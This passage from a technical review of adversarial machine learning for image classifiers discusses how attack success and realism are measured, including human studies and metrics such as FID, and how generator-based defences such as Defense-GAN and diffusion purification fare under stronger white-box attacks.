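| ResNet50 itself | 92.7% | 96.8% | 87.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 47.0% | 69.0% | 42.1% |
| Vision Transformer (ViT-B) | 29.4% | 51.2% | 35.9% |

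DiffAttack's reported success rate on the Vision Transformer varies by 22 percentage points across these papers. The gap between the best and worst diffusion attacks in any one paper's ResNet50 averages is smaller, except for LTA's lead over DiffAttack. Differences in attack settings, classifier versions and the handling of photographs that a model already misclassifies could all contribute to the variation in DiffAttack's results.

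## Measuring realism and attack success

Some of the variation in DiffAttack's results may come from how each paper calculates the success rate. Papers differ in what they count as a success and in which images they include in the denominator.

### Which images count

Suppose an attack produces 100 images and 90 of them fool the target model, so its success rate is 90%. People then look at those 90 and confirm the intended label on only 60. The other 30 show something else or nothing recognisable, so the model may not have been wrong about them, and the success rate falls to 60%.

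The same images can give several other rates. Suppose people also confirm the labels on all ten images that didn't fool the model. Suppose too that the model had already misclassified 20 of the 100 starting images, and that all 20 ended up among the 60 confirmed errors.

| Success means | Divided by | Rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | All 100 attempts | 90% | How often the model and the intended label disagree |
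| Confirmed error | All 100 attempts | 60% | How often an attempt gives a usable example |
| Confirmed error | The 90 images that fooled the model | 67% | How far to trust an apparent success |
| Confirmed error | The 70 images with a confirmed label | 86% | How often the model fails on the attack's legitimate images |
| Confirmed error, new since the attack | The 80 inputs first classified correctly | 50% | How often the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one |

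The 67% is the same kind of rate as Song and colleagues' 85% on MNIST.

Dropping the inputs that a model misclassified at the start can reverse a comparison between generators. Maryam and colleagues ran their search on a diffusion model and on a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder whose codes roughly follow a Gaussian. For ImageNet teddy bears, each generator had 100 starting images, and the target model correctly classified 87 of the diffusion model's but only 14 of the VAE's. With the smaller mutation size, people confirmed 39 of the diffusion model's 86 errors (45%) and 9 of the VAE's 14 (64%). The VAE had a higher percentage of its errors confirmed, but the diffusion model gave more confirmed errors per 100 starting images (39, compared with 9).

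Human labels can reverse a comparison too. On MNIST, with the larger mutation size, the diffusion search fooled the target model from all 87 of its usable starts, and the GAN search from 96 of 99. People confirmed 12 of the diffusion errors and 42 of the GAN's. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model did much better, with 37 confirmed errors to the GAN's 5. (The paper's text says 32 times as many, but 32 is the difference between the two counts.)

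A study also needs a rule for images on which people disagree. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, showed each image to two crowd workers and dropped it if they disagreed about whether it was valid, meaning that a person could confidently give it a label from the dataset. One tool they tested, Sinvad, searches a generator's latent space and produced 20 ImageNet images that fooled the target model. The workers agreed about only 10 of these images. They judged 6 of the 10 valid, and 5 of those 6 kept the intended label. The paper therefore reports rates of 60% for validity and 83% for keeping the label, but both workers confirmed an error in only 5 of the original 20 images.

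### Looking real, keeping the label and staying close

An image can look real without keeping its true label. Riccio and Tonella used Sinvad, a latent-space search tool, to generate house numbers showing a 5. People judged 90% of the images valid, but only 9% of the valid ones showed a 5. On MNIST, Sinvad and a second tool, which changes a generator's inner layers, produced almost entirely valid digits, but only 58% and 54% of them kept their label, compared with 99% for DLFuzz, a pixel attack. Latent search doesn't always do worse, since all 20 of the inner-layer tool's ImageNet images were valid and kept their label.

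An image can also be recognisable without looking real. Another tool, DeepJanus, redraws house numbers as black-and-white outlines that look quite unlike the photographs in the dataset. People still judged 61% of the outlines valid.

A third quality is closeness to an original, which applies only when there is one. Two photographs of the same kind of lizard both look real and share a label but may differ in nearly every pixel.

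### What each measure captures

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | The size of the change to an original | Whether people would notice the change |
| Perceptual distance, such as LPIPS | The change in a network's features | Whether the image looks real by itself |
| Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) | The difference between two sets of images | Faults in single images, and wrong labels |
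| Discriminator score | How far an image resembles the discriminator's real examples rather than its generated ones | Faults the discriminator never learned to detect |
| Auxiliary-classifier confidence | Whether another network sees the intended class | Realism, and mistakes it shares with the target model |
| Human judgement | The quality the question asks about | Any quality the question leaves out |

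FID summarises the network features of each set by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and computes

$$\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

FID doesn't use labels, so a generator that drew perfect 8s when asked for 3s, and vice versa, would still have an excellent FID over all the digits.

An auxiliary classifier has the opposite weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that its agreement doesn't ensure a realistic image, since networks can be confident about pictures that people can't recognise. Their evidence for AT-GAN's realism includes a two-dimensional map in which its digits form a separate cluster for each class, as real digits do, but crude cartoon digits could do the same.

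Automatic filters for invalid images share some of these weaknesses. Riccio and Tonella tested two that use a VAE trained on the target model's training data and reject images that the VAE reconstructs badly. The filters matched human judgments on 78% of images overall. But people rejected 26 images from the two latent-space tools, and both filters accepted all 26. On ImageNet, the VAE could probably reconstruct a meaningless jumble because it had learned the jumble's textures. The filters also rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's outlines, including those that people could read.

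Filtering may still help with other test generators. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) used a generative model to check inputs from three testing techniques and found many invalid ones, which inflated measures of how thoroughly the tests covered a network.

### Testing six attacks on people

*SCOOTER* offers the most careful human test of whether adversarial images look unmodified. Its definition starts from an image $x$ that the target model classifies correctly. An altered image $x'$ counts as an unrestricted adversarial example if people give it the same label as $x$, the model gets it wrong, and people rate it about as real as images from the original source. This excludes images generated from scratch. The study works as follows:

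1. Prolific, a recruitment service, finds people who report fluent English and normal colour vision.
2. Participants read five colour-vision test images. One mistake ends the study for them.
3. They pick out the edited photograph in six pairs and must get at least five right.
4. They rate 106 images, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fifty are untouched photographs, 50 are adversarial and six check attention.

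Three of the attention checks are badly corrupted photographs, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who fails two of the six is excluded. The study takes about 18 minutes and pays £9 an hour. In the first experiment, 74 of the 128 people invited passed every check and finished.

The statistical test has to show that two averages are nearly equal. An ordinary significance test can't do this, because it may miss a difference that exists if the study has too few people. The researchers therefore used two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference below −0.2 and the other to rule out a difference above +0.2. An attack passes only if both tests succeed at the 5% level. A mixed-effects model accounts for each person rating a different random selection of images. The limit of 0.2 comes from 50 million simulated groups of 50 participants per colour-based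 attack, in which the average rating of real photographs differed from its overall value by up to 0.19.

All six attacks had white-box access to a ResNet50 trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255. The attacks used 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the model classified correctly. Three attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, while cAdv and NCF recolour parts of it. The other three use diffusion models.

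| Attack | Type | Participants | Success rate | Adversarial rating | Real rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

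No attack passed the equivalence test. Even the smallest gap is more than five times the limit, so there is little doubt that people could tell the images apart, although failing the test alone wouldn't prove it.

The diffusion attacks looked more realistic than the colour attacks on average, with a mean gap of 1.79 compared with 2.43. AdvPP and ACA had the smallest gaps. DiffAttack did worse than SemAdv, the simplest of the six attacks, although the researchers had expected all three diffusion attacks to look more realistic than the colour attacks.

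A seventh experiment, with 50 more people, tested GA-DMI-FSA, an attack designed to transfer between models. It had the smallest gap, 1.01, and the lowest success rate, 3.6%. Across the seven attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and gap is 0.82, which suggests a trade-off between success and realism. *SCOOTER* nevertheless concludes that success against models doesn't correlate with how real the images look. Seven attacks are too few to be conclusive, and GA-DMI-FSA had less access to the target model than the others.

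The participants knew that some images had been edited, and the instructions taught them what to look for, so a casual viewer would probably notice less. Participants didn't label the images, so the study doesn't test the first part of its definition, that people give both images the same label. Some of the images counted as successes may therefore no longer match their true label. This is a particular concern for ACA, which often renders the main object abstractly.

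### How well other measures match people

*SCOOTER* also computes a Fréchet distance for each attack, using features from a newer network than the one FID uses. Of the six attacks, NCF, which people found least convincing, had the lowest (best) distance at 147, and AdvPP, which they found most convincing, had the highest (worst) at 1,865. But the comparison is unfair because NCF produced about 2,730 successful images and AdvPP only 241, and Fréchet distances tend to come out too high when there are few images. Across the six attacks, the distance tends to be lower when there are more images (rank correlation −0.83), so these results are weak evidence about whether the measure matches human judgement.

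Measures that score one image at a time avoid this problem. The researchers compared 15 of them, including LPIPS and PSNR, with the human ratings. The best overall, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the ratings for SemAdv, but less than 0.3 for every other attack and about zero for cAdv. Part of the mismatch may arise because these measures compare an image with its original, while participants judged each image alone and might never have seen the original. ACA's images only vaguely resemble their originals, yet people rated them more real than DiffAttack's.

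An AI judge costs about $4.90 for all 2,966 images, compared with £215 for a human study. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, flagged 89% to 95% of the images from the colour attacks and DiffAttack as modified. It flagged only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's, so it was least reliable on the most convincing attacks.

### Is the target model or the generator at fault?

The target model may classify a generated image as an 8 even when people confirm that it shows a clear 3, because of a faint texture that the generator leaves in its images and no camera would produce. An attacker who can submit generated images can exploit this weakness, but it may never affect ordinary photographs. Developers usually care most about errors caused by something that real inputs also contain, such as an unusual angle or background.

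Testing the target model on ordinary generated samples gives a baseline. Maryam and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 classifier with a reported accuracy of 86.4%. It labelled 87 of 100 ordinary diffusion images as intended, but only 69 of 100 GAN images. An attack that used the GAN and counted every mismatch with the intended label as a success would therefore start with a success rate of 31% before changing any latent codes. The baseline alone can't show whether the GAN or the classifier caused those 31 mismatches, so people need to label the ordinary samples too.

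A generator whose ordinary samples are good can still produce bad images during a search, because the search can reach latent codes that random sampling rarely does. On MNIST, the target model labelled 99 of the GAN's 100 ordinary digits as intended, but people confirmed fewer than half of the errors that the search found. A closer control would move codes the same distance as the search but in random directions, without using the target model. If people also reject many of those images, the distance alone is enough to explain much of the damage to the images.

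Human labels are most useful when labellers don't know the intended class or the target model's answer, and see adversarial, ordinary generated and real images mixed together. The list of possible answers can also suggest the intended class. For the ImageNet pizza images, Maryam and colleagues offered "pizza", the eight classes the target model predicted most often, and two options for other or unreal objects. A labeller unsure about a round, reddish blob might choose "pizza" only because it was on the list. Asking for a description first would reduce this risk, but someone would then have to match the descriptions to classes.

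Testing on natural images is the strongest check on whether a weakness extends beyond the generator. If errors on generated images suggest that a background causes the mistake, a developer can take new photographs of the same object with and without that background and compare the error rates. A clear difference shows that the weakness doesn't depend on the generator. If there is no difference, the developer may have misidentified the cause, or the generated images may have contained a detail that the photographs lack. Copy/paste tests apply the same idea by pasting objects into images, although this can leave unnatural edges.

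## Using latent search to defend a model

A developer can use a generator to protect a target model as well as to test it. One defence is to rebuild every input with the generator before the model classifies it, to try to remove adversarial changes. Another is to search the latent space for inputs that the model gets wrong and train the model on them.

### Classifying the closest generated image

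*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaces each input with the closest image a generator can make, then classifies the replacement. The generator comes from a Wasserstein GAN trained on clean images. The defence finds the replacement by GAN inversion, using gradient descent on the latent code to minimise the squared pixel difference from the input. It repeats the descent from several random codes because a single run often gets stuck. The target model needs no retraining, and the method doesn't depend on how the attacker made the input.

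The defence assumes that the generator can closely reproduce any legitimate image but can't reproduce an adversarial change. These demands conflict. On MNIST, with 25 descent steps, the model correctly classified 92.7% of clean digits and 79.6% of digits perturbed using FGSM on a substitute model. With 400 steps, these figures rose to 98.7% and 93.3%. With 1,600 steps, clean accuracy reached 99.6%, but accuracy under attack fell to 90.8% because the search had begun to reproduce the adversarial noise.

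The inversion also takes about 0.7 seconds per MNIST digit on one graphics card, with 200 steps and ten starting codes, whereas an undefended classifier needs only a single forward pass. Using fewer starting codes weakens the defence. With 100 steps, accuracy under attack fell from 94.6% with 20 starting codes to 53.3% with one.

The paper's black-box results give reason to doubt Defense-GAN's excellent white-box results. The white-box C&W attack cut one undefended MNIST model's accuracy to 14.1%, while the same model with Defense-GAN kept 98.9%. But the defended model scored 98.8% under white-box FGSM and only 93.1% or 91.4% when the FGSM images came from a substitute model. On Fashion-MNIST, the scores were 87.9% for the white-box attack and 58.6% or 47.9% for the transferred ones. A white-box attacker can always run a black-box attack, so a defence can't be more robust to white-box attackers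 than to black-box ones. The white-box attacks must have failed to exploit the attacker's access to the model.

### Why Defense-GAN failed

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list this pattern as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients, where a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. In Defense-GAN, the attacker would have to backpropagate through hundreds of descent steps. Seven of the nine defences examined in the paper, all from one 2018 conference, relied on obfuscated gradients.

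PixelDefend, one of the seven, moves an input to a more probable image nearby. *PixelDefend* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial examples lie mainly in low-probability regions of the training distribution. This may be true of the examples that ordinary attacks find, but an attacker who knows about the defence can look elsewhere. Athalye and colleagues cut PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%.

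One attack on Defense-GAN searched the images that its generator can make. If $G(z)$ is close to a real digit and the target model misclassifies it, a perfect inversion would return $G(z)$ unchanged and the error would remain. The search found such images, but Defense-GAN's inversion is imperfect, and the target model often correctly classified the slightly different image that it returned. Accuracy was still 55% under a second attack, which computed gradients as if the defence returned its input unchanged. The remaining protection came from the inversion's inaccuracy, not from the idea behind the defence.

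In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2019, first released in 2017), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues overcame this obstacle by searching for generated images that the model still misclassifies after small random changes. An inexact inversion then usually returns a misclassified image too. The attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%, or 5% with its original settings. It could change a digit by an $\ell_2$ length of up to 4.0, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. That change is visible, and Jalal and colleagues report no human labels, so a few of the digits may have become ambiguous, but the defence still failed unless a great many did.

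### Training on pairs of codes

The attack on Defense-GAN starts from a given digit. Jalal and colleagues also describe a more general search, which chooses both images. It looks for two codes whose images are nearly identical but get very different answers:

$$\max_{z,\,z'} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(G(z)),\, f(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two answers, $\varepsilon$ is the largest pixel change allowed, and $\eta$ is the largest distance allowed between an image and its reconstruction. If two images are within $\varepsilon$ of each other and each is within $\eta$ of its reconstruction, the reconstructions are at most $2\eta + \varepsilon$ apart. The maximum therefore bounds how much any permitted change can alter the output of a model that classifies reconstructions, no matter how poorly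 the inversion works. Like Zhao and colleagues' search, this one needs no labels.

The Robust Manifold Defense trains the target model to make this search fail. With $\psi$ for the model's weights, it solves

$$\min_\psi \; \mu \max_{\|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta + 2\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\psi(G(z)),\, f_\psi(G(z'))\big) + (1-\mu)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\, f_\psi(x_i)\big)$$

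The first term penalises different outputs for similar generated images, and the second is the ordinary loss on $N$ labelled training images. The weight $\mu$ sets the balance between them. The distance limit is larger than before because a perturbed image may lie up to $\eta + \varepsilon$ from the generator's range.

Jalal and colleagues argue that protecting against these pairs also protects against small changes to real images. The argument holds if the model classifies reconstructions. But a model that classifies the original images may label a photograph and its reconstruction differently, even when the two are within the distance limit.

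They combined the pairs with ordinary adversarial training on PGD examples. Starting from an adversarially trained MNIST model, they took one gradient step on a batch of 50 pairs, ran five more epochs of adversarial training, and repeated this about ten times. The table shows accuracy under white-box PGD with 40 steps. All three models were trained with a limit of 1.5. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

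| $\ell_2$ limit in the test | Before pair training | TRADES | After pair training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.9% | 91.9% | 96.3% |
| 2.5 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 95.2% |

The improvement is surprisingly large for about 500 pairs. Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs move the model out of a poor solution, and that further adversarial training then finds a better one. A random change to the weights might do the same, but they don't report trying one. The result at 2.5 is also suspicious, because the other models lost 14 and 22 percentage points when the limit rose by two thirds, while the pair-trained model lost only one. Athalye and colleagues warn that when a larger limit barely helps an attack, the attack may not be working properly. A test that doesn't use gradients would show whether the robustness is real.

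On CelebA gender labels, Jalal and colleagues used the min–max objective more directly. Before training, 57% of the valid pairs that the search found received different labels. After training, a new search managed this for 22%. Clean accuracy without inversion stayed at 97%. These are the accuracies with and without inversion:

| Test | Original model | Original with inversion | Pair-trained with inversion |
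|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Pair search | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| PGD, limit 0.05 | 0% | 70% | 84% |
| PGD, limit 0.1 | 0% | 62% | 75% |

Inversion lowered accuracy on clean faces by 13 points, and pair training recovered about half of that. The PGD results are weak evidence of robustness, because inversion alone scored 70% on the same test and Jalal and colleagues present it as an ineffective defence. The 0% for the pair search probably applies to an attacker who also controls the codes, since they report that none of the pairs fooled the complete defence.

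### Pixel robustness and latent robustness

A simplified model helps explain why robustness to small pixel changes differs from robustness to latent changes. Suppose the target model's score for an image $x$ is $w^\top x$, and split $w$ into a part $w_\parallel$ along the surface of images that the generator can make and a part $w_\perp$ at right angles to it. A small latent change moves the image along the surface, so it changes the score only through $w_\parallel$. Training on latent examples therefore creates no pressure to shrink $w_\perp$, which a pixel attack can still exploit. If the generator makes 784-pixel digits from 64-number latent codes, at least 720 of the 784 directions are at right angles to the surface.

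Training on pixel attacks constrains both parts of $w$, but only enough to resist changes of length $\varepsilon$. A modest latent change can move the image much further than $\varepsilon$, for example by shifting a stroke one pixel. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) supports this explanation, reporting that ordinary adversarial examples almost always leave the data manifold. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) also concludes that adversarial training concentrates on directions off the manifold and neglects examples on it. Buzhinsky and colleagues' noise-trained face classifiers fit this explanation too, since they resisted pixel changes but not latent ones.

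Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, tested both kinds of training on images from ten broad ImageNet classes. They replaced every photograph with its StyleGAN reconstruction so that each image had an exact latent code. They trained ResNet50 models on pixel changes of up to 4/255, on latent changes of up to 0.02 per coordinate, or on both. The table shows accuracy on reconstructed test images. None of the models was trained on fog or $\ell_2$ attacks.

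| Training | Clean | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD | Fog | $\ell_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Pixel examples | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% | 19.8% | 42.0% |
| Latent examples | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% | 22.4% | 5.9% |
| Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% | 31.8% | 51.4% |

Latent training raised clean accuracy by about three points, while pixel training lowered it slightly. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) still lists the main weaknesses of adversarial training as lost clean accuracy and poor resistance to unseen attacks. In Lin and colleagues' tests, combining pixel and latent examples helped with both problems but lowered accuracy by one point against pixel PGD and seven against latent PGD. Some of the benefit may come from extra training, because the combined method uses two adversarial examples per image and the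 others use one.

The advantage carried over to the original photographs, where the model trained on both kinds of examples scored 74.7% on clean images, compared with 67.2% for ordinary training and 71.1% for pixel training. But all the models had trained on reconstructions. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary model trained on the photographs themselves, which might have done better on clean images than any of them.

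Latent training can also teach a model the wrong label. If a latent change turns a 5 into a 3, training with the old label teaches the model to classify the 3 as a 5. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) avoids this by using synthetic drawings whose true label a program can recompute after every change. With correct labels, latent attacks had only limited success, and large latent changes sometimes made a drawing easier to classify. Some of the apparent weakness to latent changes on other datasets may therefore come from labels that the changes made wrong.

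More recent evidence for latent training comes from a narrower task, detecting AI-generated images. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) trains a detector on images made by changing a diffusion model's starting noise until an earlier detector fails. This raised accuracy above the 79.19% baseline by substantially more than pixel-space adversarial training did. The task suits the method especially well because every latent example is a new generated image. The test also measures accuracy on a benchmark of generated images, not resistance to an attacker, so it doesn't show how well latent training would protect an ordinary classifier.

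### Purifying images with diffusion models

Newer versions of the Defense-GAN idea use diffusion models. DiffPure, a widely tested example, adds random noise to the input and then removes it with a diffusion model. The added noise should mask the adversarial change, and the denoising should restore a realistic image. More noise removes more of the attack, but also more of the original image.

As with DiffAttack, backpropagating through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so many tests of these defences approximate the gradient. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) compute the exact gradient by saving the image at each step and recalculating the rest during backpropagation. This roughly doubles the time but keeps graphics card memory use constant.

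They attacked three purifiers on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. One attack computed the gradient as if the purifier left the image unchanged, and the other used the exact gradient. The energy-based purifier moves the input towards images that a network scores as more plausible.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Attack with approximate gradient | Attack with exact gradient |
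|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| A second diffusion purifier | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Energy-based | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |

DiffPure's developers had reported 70.64% under a better approximation, still far above 41.8%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the crude approximation fails because it treats the purifier as leaving its input unchanged, when a diffusion purifier makes structured changes even to clean images. The same study finds that purifiers rarely undo a perturbation and mostly smooth or redirect it.

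On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, an attack using exact gradients reduced the accuracy of a ResNet50 protected by DiffPure to 22%, compared with the 40.9% reported originally. For a wider network, accuracy was 34%, compared with 44.4% originally. Du and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet images, which gives a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the evidence of a drop is much stronger for the ResNet50.

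The results are harder to interpret because a purifier can return a different image each time, so the same input may be classified correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Du and colleagues therefore purify each attacked image 50 times and average the model's outputs. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% for a weaker purifier, but the test used only 64 images, all correctly classified at the start, and some of the errors may have been bad luck in a single run. Even this small test took two days on two high-end graphics cards.

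The result also depends on what the attacker knows about the purifier's random noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 46.84% with full gradients, and another of 16.8% when the randomness is controlled. The lower figure is relevant if an attacker can predict or fix the noise. A service that draws fresh, secret noise for every query should do better.

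Purification still depends on a generator whose training data includes images like those the classifier handles. When Du and colleagues protected the CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on a food dataset, its accuracy under attack fell to 7.7%. Accuracy was 37.9% with a diffusion model trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, slightly higher than the 35.5% with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

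Developers continue to report better purifiers. *PurSAMERE* (2026) claims 69.08% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at the same pixel limit, versus 39.16% for the previous best method in its test, but the attack uses approximate gradients. *NADD* (2026) also uses approximate gradients where exact ones require too much computation. Such scores could drop sharply under a full-gradient attack, as DiffPure's did. Athalye and colleagues found in 2018 that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model kept 47% accuracy at nearly the same pixel limit. The tests used different models and images, but they provide no evidence that DiffPure withstands a determined white-box attacker better than adversarial training does.

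These purification tests cover only small pixel changes. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) points out that adversarial examples made by a generator may defeat defences like Defense-GAN because they contain no explicit perturbation to remove. The same should apply to diffusion purifiers. If a generated 3 already looks like a typical 3, a good purifier should change it little, and the target model may still misclassify it. Latent-space attacks that start from a photograph could cause similar trouble. Shaar and colleagues' changes, for example, are mostly broad and smooth, so denoising may leave them in place.
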